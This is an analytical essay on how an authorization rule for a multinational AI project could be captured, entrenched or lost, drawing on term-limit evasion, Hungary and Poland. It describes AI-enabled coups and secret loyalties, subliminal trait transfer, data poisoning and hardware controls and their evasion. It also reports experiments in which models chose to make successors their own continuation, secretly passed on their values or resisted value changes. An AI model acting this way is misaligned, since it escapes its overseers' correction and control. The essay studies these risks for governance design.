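Term limits are a better test of capture because a leader who changes one usually benefits personally and the attempt is easy to see. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers presidents in more than 100 countries from 2000 onwards. About a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay longer. About two-thirds of the attempts used constitutional amendment, and about a third of all attempts failed.

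None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. Those who did not amend it might ask a court to reinterpret the term limit, claim that a new constitution had reset their term count, delay an election or install a loyal successor. Presidents evidently cared enough about formal rules to want a legal way around the limit, but if one was blocked, they could often try another.

Bolivia's difficult amendment procedure worked as intended in February 2016, when voters rejected an amendment that would have let Evo Morales run again. But in 2017 the constitutional court decided that the term limit violated his rights, so he was able to run in 2019 without an amendment.

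El Salvador abolished presidential term limits even though its constitution put them beyond amendment. In 2021, a new legislature in which President Nayib Bukele's party held a two-thirds majority replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber. The new judges ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term, which he won in 2024. In July 2025, the legislature voted 57 to 3 to allow indefinite re-election. The ban on amending term limits depended on judges whom the president's allies could replace.

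An authorization rule would need interpreters too, whether a court, a technical committee or the people who write the training examples. If five of the nine founders could appoint those interpreters, those five might be able to change what the rule means in practice without the votes to amend it.

Courts seldom stopped the presidents in Versteeg and colleagues' survey who tried to outstay their term limits, though Colombia's did block a third term for Álvaro Uribe in 2010. Failed attempts more often met wide resistance from the public and other politicians. In Burkina Faso in 2014, crowds set fire to the parliament building as its members prepared to vote on an amendment that would have let President Blaise Compaoré run again. He resigned the next day and fled. The survey doesn't count presidents who never tried because they expected to fail, so it probably understates how much term limits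 restrain them.

### Hungary's two-thirds majorities

In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won enough seats to amend Hungary's constitution without the opposition. Amendments required the votes of two-thirds of all members of parliament, which would normally have forced the government to get opposition support. The two parties won 53 per cent of the party-list vote, but the electoral system gave them 263 of the 386 seats, or 68 per cent.

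The constitution had one stricter rule, which required a four-fifths vote of parliament to set the procedure for writing a new constitution. But an ordinary two-thirds vote could amend that rule, and Fidesz used one to repeal it. *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele, 2012) counts twelve constitutional amendments in the government's first year. Parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, in April 2011, with 262 votes in favour.

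The same majority then weakened the courts that might have objected. It gave itself control over nominations to the Constitutional Court, enlarged the court from eleven judges to fifteen and restricted its power to review tax and budget laws. It also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges to 62, which forced out many senior ones. The European Union's top court found the lower retirement age unlawful in 2012. But in 2013 the government lifted the age limit so that five judges it favored could stay on the Constitutional Court, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026).

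Parliament also rewrote the electoral law. At the next election, in 2014, Fidesz won 45 per cent of the list vote and 133 of 199 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. It held such a majority for fourteen of its sixteen years in power, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026).

Fidesz then protected what it had done by passing several hundred "cardinal" laws, which only a two-thirds majority can change, on subjects including farmland and the central bank. Orbán wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments (Molnár 2026, *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét*). The two-thirds rule, which had not restrained Fidesz, would have restrained any successor that won by a normal margin.

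In April 2026, the Tisza party of Péter Magyar, Orbán's successor, won its own two-thirds majority. In June, parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit counts Orbán's past terms and so prevents his return, but it will also bind Magyar (Bayer, *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*, 2026). In July, parliament voted 139 to 6, with Fidesz boycotting, for an amendment aimed at removing the president, an Orbán-era appointee (ABC News, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*, 2026). The amendment also set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges (New Vision, *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal*, 2026), which would end the term of the court's president.

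Human Rights Watch accepts that the new government has a mandate to repair the damage, but compared the retirement rule to what Fidesz did in 2011 and criticised the five days allowed for public comment. Magyar's supporters can reply that Fidesz had filled these institutions with loyalists, and that leaving them in place would have let a defeated party obstruct the government. Both arguments have some merit. Any government with enough votes could meet the threshold, whether it was repairing institutions or capturing them.

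Sputnik's *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026) reported that by early December Magyar was promising a bill for a new constitution within days. HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026) reported that his party also wants a more proportional electoral system, so that no single party can easily win a constitutional majority again. That addresses the cause of the trouble in 2010 more directly than a higher threshold would, since one party could then cast two-thirds of parliament's votes.

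A joint AI project could have the same weakness from the beginning. Under Forethought's treaty text, the United States could start with 67.5 per cent of the votes that count, close to Fidesz's share of seats in 2010. Six of nine governments could also act like one party if they shared a patron.

### What a government can do without two-thirds

Poland's Law and Justice party won a parliamentary majority in 2015 but never had the two-thirds it needed to amend the constitution. It left the text unchanged and instead targeted the court that interpreted it. The president, who came from the party, refused to swear in three judges whom the previous parliament had properly elected. The new parliament chose others and passed laws that changed how the court worked.

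The threshold still made a difference. Opponents of the Polish government could point out that it was breaking the constitution, whereas Fidesz could often say that it was following the one it had written. But a high threshold protected the text better than the institution. Gafni sees this weakness in separate amendment rules, since a majority can often get its way through budgets and appointments instead.

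Blocked amendments do not always lead to capture, because informal change can keep a rigid rule workable. Albert describes how Americans have turned from formal amendment to judicial interpretation, major statutes and presidential practice, and Elkins and colleagues credit judges with making the eighteenth-century US Constitution suitable for modern life. But informal change also shifts power to whoever interprets the rule, and the members may not have chosen those people with that power in mind.

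### How AI could change the prize

Presidents who overstayed their terms still needed soldiers, police and officials to obey them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group that controlled advanced AI could seize power without such help.

They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader. A developer could give the systems a secret loyalty, which they might pass on when they help build their successors. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or cyberattacks. The danger exists even if the systems do exactly what their controllers want.

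If they are right, past rates of success are a poor guide. About a third of the attempts to evade term limits failed, largely because other people resisted, and Hungary's voters eventually removed Orbán. A bloc that captured the authorization rule of a very capable AI could face less resistance afterwards, and an international project has no general election in which voters could remove the bloc. The bloc could then entrench its new rule, as Fidesz did with the cardinal laws, and have AI enforce it.

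This is a serious reason to require several governments' approval for the most dangerous uses, such as giving the AI control of weapons. Each government would provide some of the check that reluctant soldiers once did. It is a much weaker reason to give every founder a veto over all amendments, since any of the nine might have an authoritarian leader. Setting different thresholds for different provisions might help.

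The argument remains a conjecture about systems and institutions that do not yet exist in the form it requires. Nobody has taken over a state by replacing its soldiers and officials with AI. That would require AI that can act reliably in the physical world, or a government willing to hand AI control of the armed forces. Rival states and the intended victims might also have capable AI, and could use it to expose the plot or defend themselves. Davidson and colleagues give reasons to think that a small group could gain a decisive lead, but past coups and constitutional amendments cannot show how likely that is.

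## Whether a rule trained into AI models would last

Advanced AI could help a faction capture a rule and could also keep that rule in force. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could keep an institution pursuing a fixed purpose for millions of years. They claim that this would be feasible, not that people are likely to do it. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and argue that it could preserve the institution's purpose exactly, carry it out faithfully and stop anyone from disrupting it.

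### Preserving a purpose, carrying it out and defending it

Written laws lose information when their drafters die, because nobody can then ask them about cases they did not foresee. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing an AI system that has learned the rule's purpose in detail, partly by discussing borderline cases with the founders. Later generations could restart it and ask, for example, whether lending a model to an ally's navy counts as "deployment".

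Because the system is a digital file, people can copy it exactly and repair random damage by comparing the copies. If each copy independently had a 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point in the file, a majority of three copies would be wrong there about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of seven about once in 3 million. If the copies were kept in different countries, a fire or an earthquake would not destroy them all. This part of the argument is solid, but copying protects the file only from accidents, and its owners could still delete every copy.

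Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that AI would carry out the purpose faithfully, because nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI the purpose its developers intend. They expect this problem to be solved given enough time and effort, partly because a stable institution would need only human-level AI and could accept slow, expensive safety methods if it kept rival systems out of use.

The AI would also have to keep its purpose as it learned about a changing world. The institution could keep resetting the AI to a tested earlier version, have several copies judge the same question, or have less experienced copies check more experienced ones. If a new argument kept making the copies disagree, a very cautious institution could stop them from hearing it, or even halt the research that produced it. Finnveden and colleagues know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they concede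 they cannot rule out every source of drift.

In one imagined scenario, a large majority of the world's powers has agreed to create and arm an institution with unrivalled economic and military power to prevent disruption. The institution could build enough loyal AI to outnumber its opponents and watch anyone who might make weapons of mass destruction or set up a rival. The nine founders do not include China, and their project might never become that dominant.

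MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a dominant power could use AI to enforce a constitution. The power would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim at enforcing it, then give the AI the means to do so, for example by having every military and police AI obey the constitution. It would also store copies of the AI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that the working systems had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution in place of the Supreme Court.

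He argues that two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that all the other's military and police AI followed it. They would need better ways to work out a model's aims from its weights. He thinks both sides might want such a treaty, though not necessarily a permanent one. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that states could build AI to enforce a compromise between them, which would address the commitment problems that Fearon and Powell describe.

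### What members could no longer do

People can ignore an outdated treaty, reinterpret it or leave it, as governments did with several of the founding vetoes. But they need officials, judges and soldiers who will go along with them. If AI did those jobs and remained faithful to the original text, the rule would no longer weaken when staff changed their minds or the people who wrote it died. Jefferson calculated that half of a generation's adults die in under nineteen years, but a stored file has no comparable lifespan.

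If seven of the nine founders wanted to carry on without the two estranged ones, they could tell a human staff to accept seven approvals, but an AI trained on the rule would refuse. The effect of that refusal depends on what else the AI controls. If it only withholds its own help, the seven lose its services but can train another model, provided they have the computing power. If it runs their armed forces and prevents anyone from building AI without the rule, they cannot escape the rule. An authorization rule requires only that the AI refuse unauthorized requests. MacAskill's procedure adds enforcement, and founders who might want to change the rule later should be much more reluctant to agree to enforcement.

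Whether an AI would lock in the founding states also depends on the rule it preserves. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist every change except those it endorses, such as the results of democratic votes. An AI could enforce a rule requiring approval from whichever governments two-thirds of the members choose as faithfully as one requiring approval from nine named governments. Enforcing the first rule would protect the members' ability to change the list. Exact preservation makes the choice of amendment rule more important, because a mistake in it would be harder to undo.

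### How a rule could reach the next model

All of this depends on keeping the original model available, and developers currently replace their models often. Error correction can preserve a model's file but cannot put the rule into a new model, so the rule would have to reach each successor in some other way.

Developers could train the successor on the same governing document. Joe Carlsmith, one of the writers of Claude's constitution, says in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that such a document is more important for creating and grading training data than as a set of instructions to the model. People could therefore change the rule by editing either the document or the training examples derived from it. They might even do so unintentionally. If the document requires nine approvals but all nine founders agree in every training example, the model gets no practice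 in refusing when only eight agree. Developers may also keep a rule out of habit. MacAskill said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the way companies design AI character now could set a precedent for superintelligence.

An earlier model could also pass the rule on by writing or grading training material for later models. Claude already helps to write its own training data, and Anthropic says Claude also ranks possible responses, which the company can use to train future versions. If the members replaced the nine-founder rule but kept a model trained on it as the grader, that model might give higher marks to answers that follow the old rule. To guard against this, the members could choose another grader, give the existing one the new text, or check its rankings.

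If an AI system helped design its successor, it might also choose the mix of training data, run the training and decide which version was best. People could review those choices, or keep for themselves the decision about whose approval the successor needs. But the more of this work they delegate, the fewer of them will know whether the successor still has the rule.

Finally, the project could refuse to release any successor that lacked the rule. Members could then change the rule by changing that requirement or the inspectors' test, or by arguing that a new system is not a successor. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) points out that a system's technical descent does not settle what it inherits, because a governing process has to decide which descendants count. For example, a small model trained on the main model's answers would behave much like it but share none of its weights,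 so somebody would have to decide whether the rule covered it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking what an old model writes may not reveal everything it passes on. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that one model can acquire another's traits from seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else, train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student sometimes favours cats too.

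Cloud and colleagues found this when the teacher and student shared a base model, the model that developers then train further, but not when their base models had been trained independently. Their explanation is that two models with the same starting weights respond similarly to training, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers also becomes more like the teacher in other ways.

Some later results support this limit. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues ran the number experiment between two model families, OLMo and Qwen, in both directions and for three animals. The student named the animal less often in four of the six cases, and the largest increase was from 11.9 to 13.2 per cent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a teacher that had learned to count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy. Training on the teacher's answers to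 unrelated questions made a student from the same base model better at counting letters, but the accuracy of a student from a different base model went from 9.8 to 9.5 per cent.

In the newest and largest test, a shared base model helped a great deal but was not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the teacher's and student's starting weights, the order of their training data, their size and their architecture. They compared each student with controls that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

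| What the teacher and student share | Students that exceeded every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Model family, but not size | 18% | 1.9 points |
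| Neither model family nor architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Results from Tang and colleagues for students trained on numbers. All but the last row use models from the Pythia family. The gain is the rise in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal, in percentage points.*

Even the weakest of these effects appeared far more often than chance would explain. But the models were small, with 160 million parameters in most of the detailed experiments, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required enough training to damage the student model's general ability.

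The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues gave a Qwen model a preference for wolves in this way, and it mentioned wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers when they kept the opening instruction from training. Without that instruction, it did so in 13 per cent, not far above the starting 9 per cent. The preference also disappeared when they adjusted all of the model's weights instead of training the small add-on that many developers use because it is cheaper. Tang and colleagues, however, got transfer when they adjusted all the weights of a Pythia model, so the method probably matters less than Nief and colleagues' title suggests.

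Training data is usually richer than bare numbers, and may carry more of a model's values. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of teacher models to side with opposite groups in American opinion surveys, such as Democrats and Republicans. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. Student models trained only on those answers leaned towards their own teacher's side, including students from other model families.

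An old model that graded a successor's training could pass on a leaning that nobody noticed in the data. But a leaning is much simpler than an authorization rule, which specifies which actions need approval, who has to give it and how many approvals are enough. None of these experiments tried to transmit anything so exact. A successor might pick up a vague deference to the nine founders without learning that eight approvals are too few. That could be worse than inheriting nothing, because casual tests would suggest that the model had learned the rule.

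### Whether trained values survive further training

After pretraining a model on a vast amount of text, developers usually train it to imitate chosen examples, and then adjust it by comparing or rewarding its answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced models' values through these later stages and found that the imitation stage largely determined them. Further training on widely used sets of comparisons changed the values little, though comparisons that gave a strong signal could shift them.

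Liu and colleagues tested how easily developers can reverse a model's values. They made eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B that agreed with Democrats from 0 to 99 per cent of the time on questions that divide the two parties' supporters. They then trained each version again on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers. Training the versions by imitation again could bring them all to an even balance, with mixtures 40 to 60 per cent Democratic. When they trained on comparisons between answers instead, a balanced mixture left the versions close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers. With some combinations of comparisons and rewards, no mixture produced an even balance.

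A value that training had reversed was also easier to change than one that had been there from the beginning. After two rounds of training, Liu and colleagues trained the models a little more on answers from the opposing side. Models that had switched sides between those rounds changed 35 to 37 per cent of their partisan answers, compared with 20 to 26 per cent for models that had kept to one side. If the members replaced the nine-founder rule by retraining an existing model, the retrained model might be easier to push back to the old rule than a model that had never learned it. Founders that had lost their vetoes would have a reason to try this, and could do so if they had access to the weights.

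Values learned in pretraining may last longer than those added by fine-tuning, the adjustment of an already trained model. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Ji and colleagues found in 2025 that further training quickly erases fine-tuned behaviour, while behaviour from pretraining is far more robust. Founders who wanted a durable rule could therefore put it into the pretraining text. A later majority would have more trouble removing it, and might have to train a new model from scratch, at much greater cost.

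Researchers have also found that models sometimes resist changes to their values.

Outsiders can nevertheless change a good deal if they have the weights. *Thomson* (2026), by a team that included Imperial College London, reports moving the expressed values of openly available models towards a constitution their developers had not written, with almost no loss of capability. Changing expressed values is easier than removing a rule that developers have tried to protect, but the result suggests that training alone would not entrench a rule very strongly against anyone with the weights and the necessary skill. Changing the authorization rule would then be about as hard as obtaining the weights. That would help forty members replace an outdated rule together, but it would also create a risk that one member could copy the weights and change the rule alone.

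### When a model helps to build its successor

A model that helps develop new models might influence more than the training data. Hao and Ho (2026) tested this in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* by giving five openly available models hypothetical choices. In one scenario, the model has developed a more capable successor and must decide whether to make it a continuation of itself, have it put the old model's instructions above those of the operator (the party in charge), or have it follow the operator. The unmodified models chose the last option 96 per cent of the time.

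Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what the model's "I" refers to. The dialogues expressed no wishes or goals. Some versions learned that "I" meant their whole model family, others that it meant their objective or their preferences. These versions handed the successor to the operator only 41 to 46 per cent of the time and made it their own continuation 43 to 48 per cent of the time. Versions that identified with their exact weights or with a single running process still chose the operator about 85 per cent of the time.

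In another scenario, the models could choose which view of the self to emphasise in the successor's training. Depending on the version, they favoured their own view in 67 to 88 per cent of answers. Developers have begun to look for related behaviour. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question in which a model can secretly pass its own values to its successor in place of the official specification.

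These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and no model trained another. They still suggest how an authorization rule could change without anyone editing it. A small set of training dialogues about a model's identity, which the nine governments might regard as a matter of style, could affect whether the next model answers to the governments or to its predecessor. If the predecessor had learned the nine-founder rule, it might pass the rule on after the members had abolished it, or it might pass on some other trait and not the rule. Hao and Ho did not test either case.

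### How closely models follow their governing documents

A rule can reach a successor model and still have little effect, because models do not always follow their written guidelines. *SpecEval* (2025) compared how consistently companies' models followed the companies' own published guidelines and found a gap of nearly 20 per cent between companies.

In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) looked separately at firm requirements, identified by words such as "must". For each requirement, they wrote a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and a request that pressed the model to break it. Another AI model judged the answers.

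| Model | Document | Answers that broke a firm requirement | Requirements broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's Model Spec | 58 of 160 | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | Claude's constitution | 3 of 87 | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku | Claude's constitution | 0 of 88 | 0% |

*Results from Rhodes and Singer, with each model tested on its own company's document.*

The comparison is unfair to GPT-4o in some ways. OpenAI released the tested version sixteen months before that edition of the Model Spec, so OpenAI could not have trained it on the text. The two Claude models broke more requirements in the Model Spec than in their own constitution, which suggests the Spec is harder to satisfy. On a smaller set of questions, the newer GPT-5.5 broke the Spec's firm requirements 31.7 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent for GPT-4o. The Claude models still did better on the same questions,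 at 22.0 and 23.2 per cent, although Anthropic had not trained them on OpenAI's document.

The exact percentages are uncertain too. When Rhodes and Singer used judges from other companies on a sample of the answers, GPT-4o's failure rate on its own document ranged from 22.5 to 42.5 per cent. Their method tended to drop qualifications from the requirements, which would make models look less compliant than they were. They also left out 88 rules that they could not test without asking for prohibited content, and models probably follow many of those most reliably. Models might follow an authorization rule just as reliably, since developers would presumably train it with special care.

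Even a low failure rate could be too high for a rule that protects states from one another. Claude Sonnet broke a firm requirement in 3.4 per cent of its answers. If a model failed to apply the nine-founder rule that often, and each attempt were independent, a government that made 100 unapproved requests would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Haiku's perfect score does not rule out a similar failure rate, because a model with a true failure rate of 3 per cent would pass all 88 independent tests about 7 per cent of the time.

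A model might also wrongly refuse an action that all nine governments had approved, perhaps because one approval arrived in an unusual form. A founder could exploit this to block an action without openly using its veto.

### Fading unnoticed or persisting unwanted

None of these experiments tested an authorization rule shared by several states or followed a rule through a long series of models, but they make two opposite failures plausible.

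The rule might be lost without anyone deciding to end it, so its survival would depend heavily on people continuing to check it. As an illustration, suppose the project replaces its model every year, and each successor has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the rule intact. If nobody restores the rule after a loss, it has a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty replacements. If inspectors find and repair nine out of ten losses before release, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

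The rule could fade from a model without anyone noticing for years, because it has a visible effect only when someone asks for an action without the required approvals. The members might discover the loss in a crisis, when one government first tried to act alone. Whoever ran the training would gain most from the loss, even if they hadn't intended it. In Forethought's draft, the United States runs the project from day to day, so the smaller founders would have the most reason to insist on testing whether the models still follow the rule.

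The rule might also persist even after the states that wrote it want to change it. Suppose that in 2050 all forty members, including the nine founders, agree to give approval rights to a rotating council. They rewrite the governing document, but developers use the old model to grade the new one during training, which passes on the old model's tendencies. The new model's pretraining text also contains decades of public writing about the founders' authority. In most tests the new model asks the council for approval, but in an unfamiliar emergency it waits for approval from the nine founders, even though two of those governments might no longer respond.

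With present methods, people could probably correct that model once they found the fault, by retraining it or starting again from a different base model. Correcting it would be much harder if AI already ran the members' defences and treated retraining as a breach of the rule, as it might under MacAskill's procedure. While people can still retrain the AI, the rule seems more likely to fade than to become impossible to change, because it could be lost each time a model is replaced. The more enforcement the members hand over to AI, the more they should worry about being unable to change the rule.

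## Mechanisms for changing the rule safely

Members who rely on machines to enforce an authorization rule also need those machines to accept a change to it. A good mechanism would let the members make a justified change even when a founder objects, and would stop a faction from making an unjustified one. No procedure can guarantee both, because nobody can tell from a vote count whether a change is justified. Some designs still do better than others at both, and the result often depends on details such as what happens when a vote fails.

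### How AI chips could enforce a rule

The most detailed engineering proposal concerns AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with a built-in security processor that blocks any computation that breaks agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Governments could use the same processor for an authorization rule, so that the chips would not train a successor model until the required governments had digitally signed the request. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it. The chips would restrain only projects that ran their models on them.

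In the basic scheme, a new version of the rules takes effect only if every approver signs it. The approvers would be major states or groups of states, and the manufacturer would store in each chip the information needed to check their signatures. This prevents any state from rewriting the rules alone. It also lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can become, because a new restriction needs its signature too.

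Each version expires after a set time, for example three months, and a chip locks down if its owner has not installed a newer one by then. Without an expiry date, a government that disliked a new restriction could keep the old version. Governments could instead ask one another to prove which version they were running, but a government might pass the check with the new version and then go back to the old one. Even if the chips prevented that, a government might delay installing the new version until the others had done so.

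If each version of the rule expires and every new version needs all the signatures, one approver can threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. The threat would be most serious from a state that had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips, because its data centres would keep running while the others stopped. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority of the approvers, extend the current version.

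### Who can keep an old version in force

Extension prevents a shutdown by keeping the old rules in force, which is what a founder defending its privileges wants. In the simplest variant, a single approver can extend the current version. New Zealand could then veto every new version and renew the founders' version by itself four times a year, indefinitely.

Easy extension could also leave two versions in force at once. If all nine founders signed stricter rules after learning of a new danger, one of them could secretly extend the old version for some of its own data centres, and the chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie consider having chips prove which version they run, but a government could claim that the missing chips had been lost in transit. Another remedy is to keep each approver's key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs and never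 signs two versions for the same period. They leave its details to further research.

The device would work only if the group signing a new version had to overlap with the group signing an extension. If a new version needs signatures from k of n approvers and an extension needs e, at least one government must sign both whenever k + e is greater than n. With nine approvers and seven signatures required for a new version, an extension must therefore need at least three. Three governments can also block a new version, so if extensions need only three signatures, any group large enough to block a change can also keep the old version in force.

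| Signatures needed to extend | Fewest governments that can keep the old version in force | Fewest governments that can shut the chips down | Can two versions be in force if nobody signs both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | No |
| 7 (no separate extension) | 7 | 3 | No |

*Calculated for nine approvers, seven of whom must sign any new version.*

Making extension harder weakens the founders' hold on the old rules but lets a smaller group threaten a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie mention that some people might welcome this threat because it would ensure that AI development continued only with every major party's consent. That would be more practical if the veto applied only to chips used for research and development, not those running critical systems. Welcoming the threat is reasonable as a check on reckless development, but not when the blocked change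 would repair a fault.

### Alternatives to unanimity

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, gives a short program for k-of-n approval. The chip ignores unknown and duplicate signers, counts the valid signatures, and accepts the update when the count reaches k. An update can also change k or the list of signers. Under a 7-of-9 rule, New Zealand alone could no longer block a change, but seven governments could remove the other two from the list with a single update, much as in Gafni's model.

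Aarne and Petrie worry that a majority could use its votes to slow down the type of chip that one state depends on, or to make a leading state share its technology. They expect each major state to demand enough votes to block changes by itself, which would restore the veto. But states might accept a k-of-n rule if each was unsure whether it would later be in the majority or isolated. The best time to agree on one is therefore at the signing, before states know which others they will be in conflict with.

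Losing a vote would be less frightening if the chips always allowed certain uses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) compares such a fallback to a bill of rights. When a version expired, the chips would still run small computations and specific models that the authorities had approved as safe. A founder that refused to sign could no longer threaten to shut down other countries' hospitals, and a government that lost a vote could reject the new rules and keep its basic services. However, nobody could force owners to update the fallback, so a security flaw in it might never be fixed, and a model with permanent approval might later prove dangerous. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept a fallback that kept it out of frontier research indefinitely.

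The chips could also reject certain updates, whoever signs them. A program that recognises a rule as unfair to particular states is hard to write, but one that checks a list or a number is much easier. For example, chips could reject any update that removed a government from the list without its own signature. Seven founders could then never expel two others, but every founder would have a permanent veto over its own removal, much as an American state can veto the loss of its equal vote in the Senate. To keep change possible, chips could instead reject any update that required more than four-fifths of the approvers to sign later ones. A faction that gained control could then not require unanimity to change its new rule.

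Aarne and Petrie also discuss rules that can only be loosened. Governments could create them by making updates optional, since owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom. This might be suitable if a serious accident had led governments to start with very strict rules. But governments would be unable to restrict a danger they discovered later, and computations that the chips already allowed could become dangerous as training methods improved.

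Suppose the members could change the authorization rule only to loosen it. Their ability to add an approver would then depend on how many signatures the rule requires. If every approver must sign, adding Brazil makes approval harder to get, so the members could remove approvers but never add one. If any seven signatures are enough, adding Brazil makes approval easier, so the members could add it.

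All these schemes have the advantage that a chip can count signatures without interpreting anything. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could always identify a dangerous computation, because the danger often depends on what people do with the result. A chip could require nine signatures before a training run, but deciding whether a request to the finished model amounted to an attack on a member would take judgment. States could also probably break the best current secure casings, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, though the cost per chip is hard to estimate.

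### Naming governments or following a treaty

When developers train a model to follow the rule, they could have it require approval from the nine founders by name or from whichever governments the project's treaty, as lawfully amended, currently lists.

A rule that names governments is fairly easy to test, and the model does not have to decide whether an amendment is valid. But whenever the list changed, the members would have to retrain the model and then withdraw every older copy. A founder with a veto over training could block the retraining.

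The legal paper *Treaty-Following AI* proposes an alternative in which AI agents obey the state that deploys them unless an action would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would find the relevant provisions, interpret them, and refuse if the risk of a breach was too high. Developers could keep the agent up to date by retraining it often or by letting it consult a database of the agreements in force. With a database, the members could give Brazil approval rights by amending the treaty, and every model that consulted the database would apply the change without retraining.

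The database would then be an obvious target, because anyone who could insert a false amendment could redirect every model that relied on it. The paper describes a certified text in an authenticated repository, but somebody would still have to certify each amendment. If certification required the signatures of all nine founders, any one of them could block a validly adopted amendment by refusing to sign, which would restore the old veto. The members could instead set up five registries in different countries and let any three certify an amendment, with no right to judge its merits.

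Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main agreement on how to interpret treaties, an interpreter considers both a treaty's text and how the parties have applied it since signing. UN members softened the Security Council veto in this way when they began to treat resolutions as passed even if a permanent member abstained. An AI model that follows a treaty could apply a similar change without a formal amendment, which would help if a founding state stopped responding.

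Evidence of what governments have done is much easier to fake than a certified text. *Treaty-Following AI* cites the Pravda network, which produced as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. Later tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33 per cent of the time. A faction could similarly flood the internet with reports that the members had long accepted seven approvals instead of nine. The paper suggests that models could be limited to authenticated records of how the parties had applied the treaty.

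A model could also favour one side even if the records it reads are genuine. Government lawyers often defend the interpretation that suits their own state, and the paper predicts that states will want the same from their AI agents. This would be a serious problem in a joint project, where one model serves governments with opposing interests. Lack of legal skill may be a smaller obstacle, since AI-written submissions to the 2025 Jessup moot court competition in international law earned average to superior scores. But experiments have found that the reasoning a model presents doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so the parties might have to test its decisions on many cases until they were satisfied, rather than rely on its explanations.

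A tribunal could settle questions the model could not, including whether the members had validly adopted an amendment. It could also rule on hypothetical cases in advance, so that the model had precedents to follow. According to the paper, this could avoid locking models into one text from one moment, but the tribunal might drift from what the states intended and lead some of them to withdraw. Whoever appointed the judges would also gain influence over the rule, as in El Salvador.

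Withdrawal is easier to handle in a treaty than in a list of names, because a list would still require approval from governments that had left. A treaty could exclude governments that withdraw and state how many approvals the model then needs. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves open when states should be able to withdraw. It also accepts amendments that bind only some parties, as long as each state's agents can tell which version applies to that state. That may work for agents run by separate governments, but a joint model cannot follow two lists of approvers for the same action. The project's treaty would therefore have to make every valid amendment binding on all members and let those that could not accept it leave.

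### Votes that follow a formula

A formula can move votes between members without an amendment, as it did at Intelsat. In the Council of the European Union, most decisions need the support of 55 per cent of the governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Council updates the population figures every year, so when Britain left in 2020, the remaining members did not have to renegotiate their weights.

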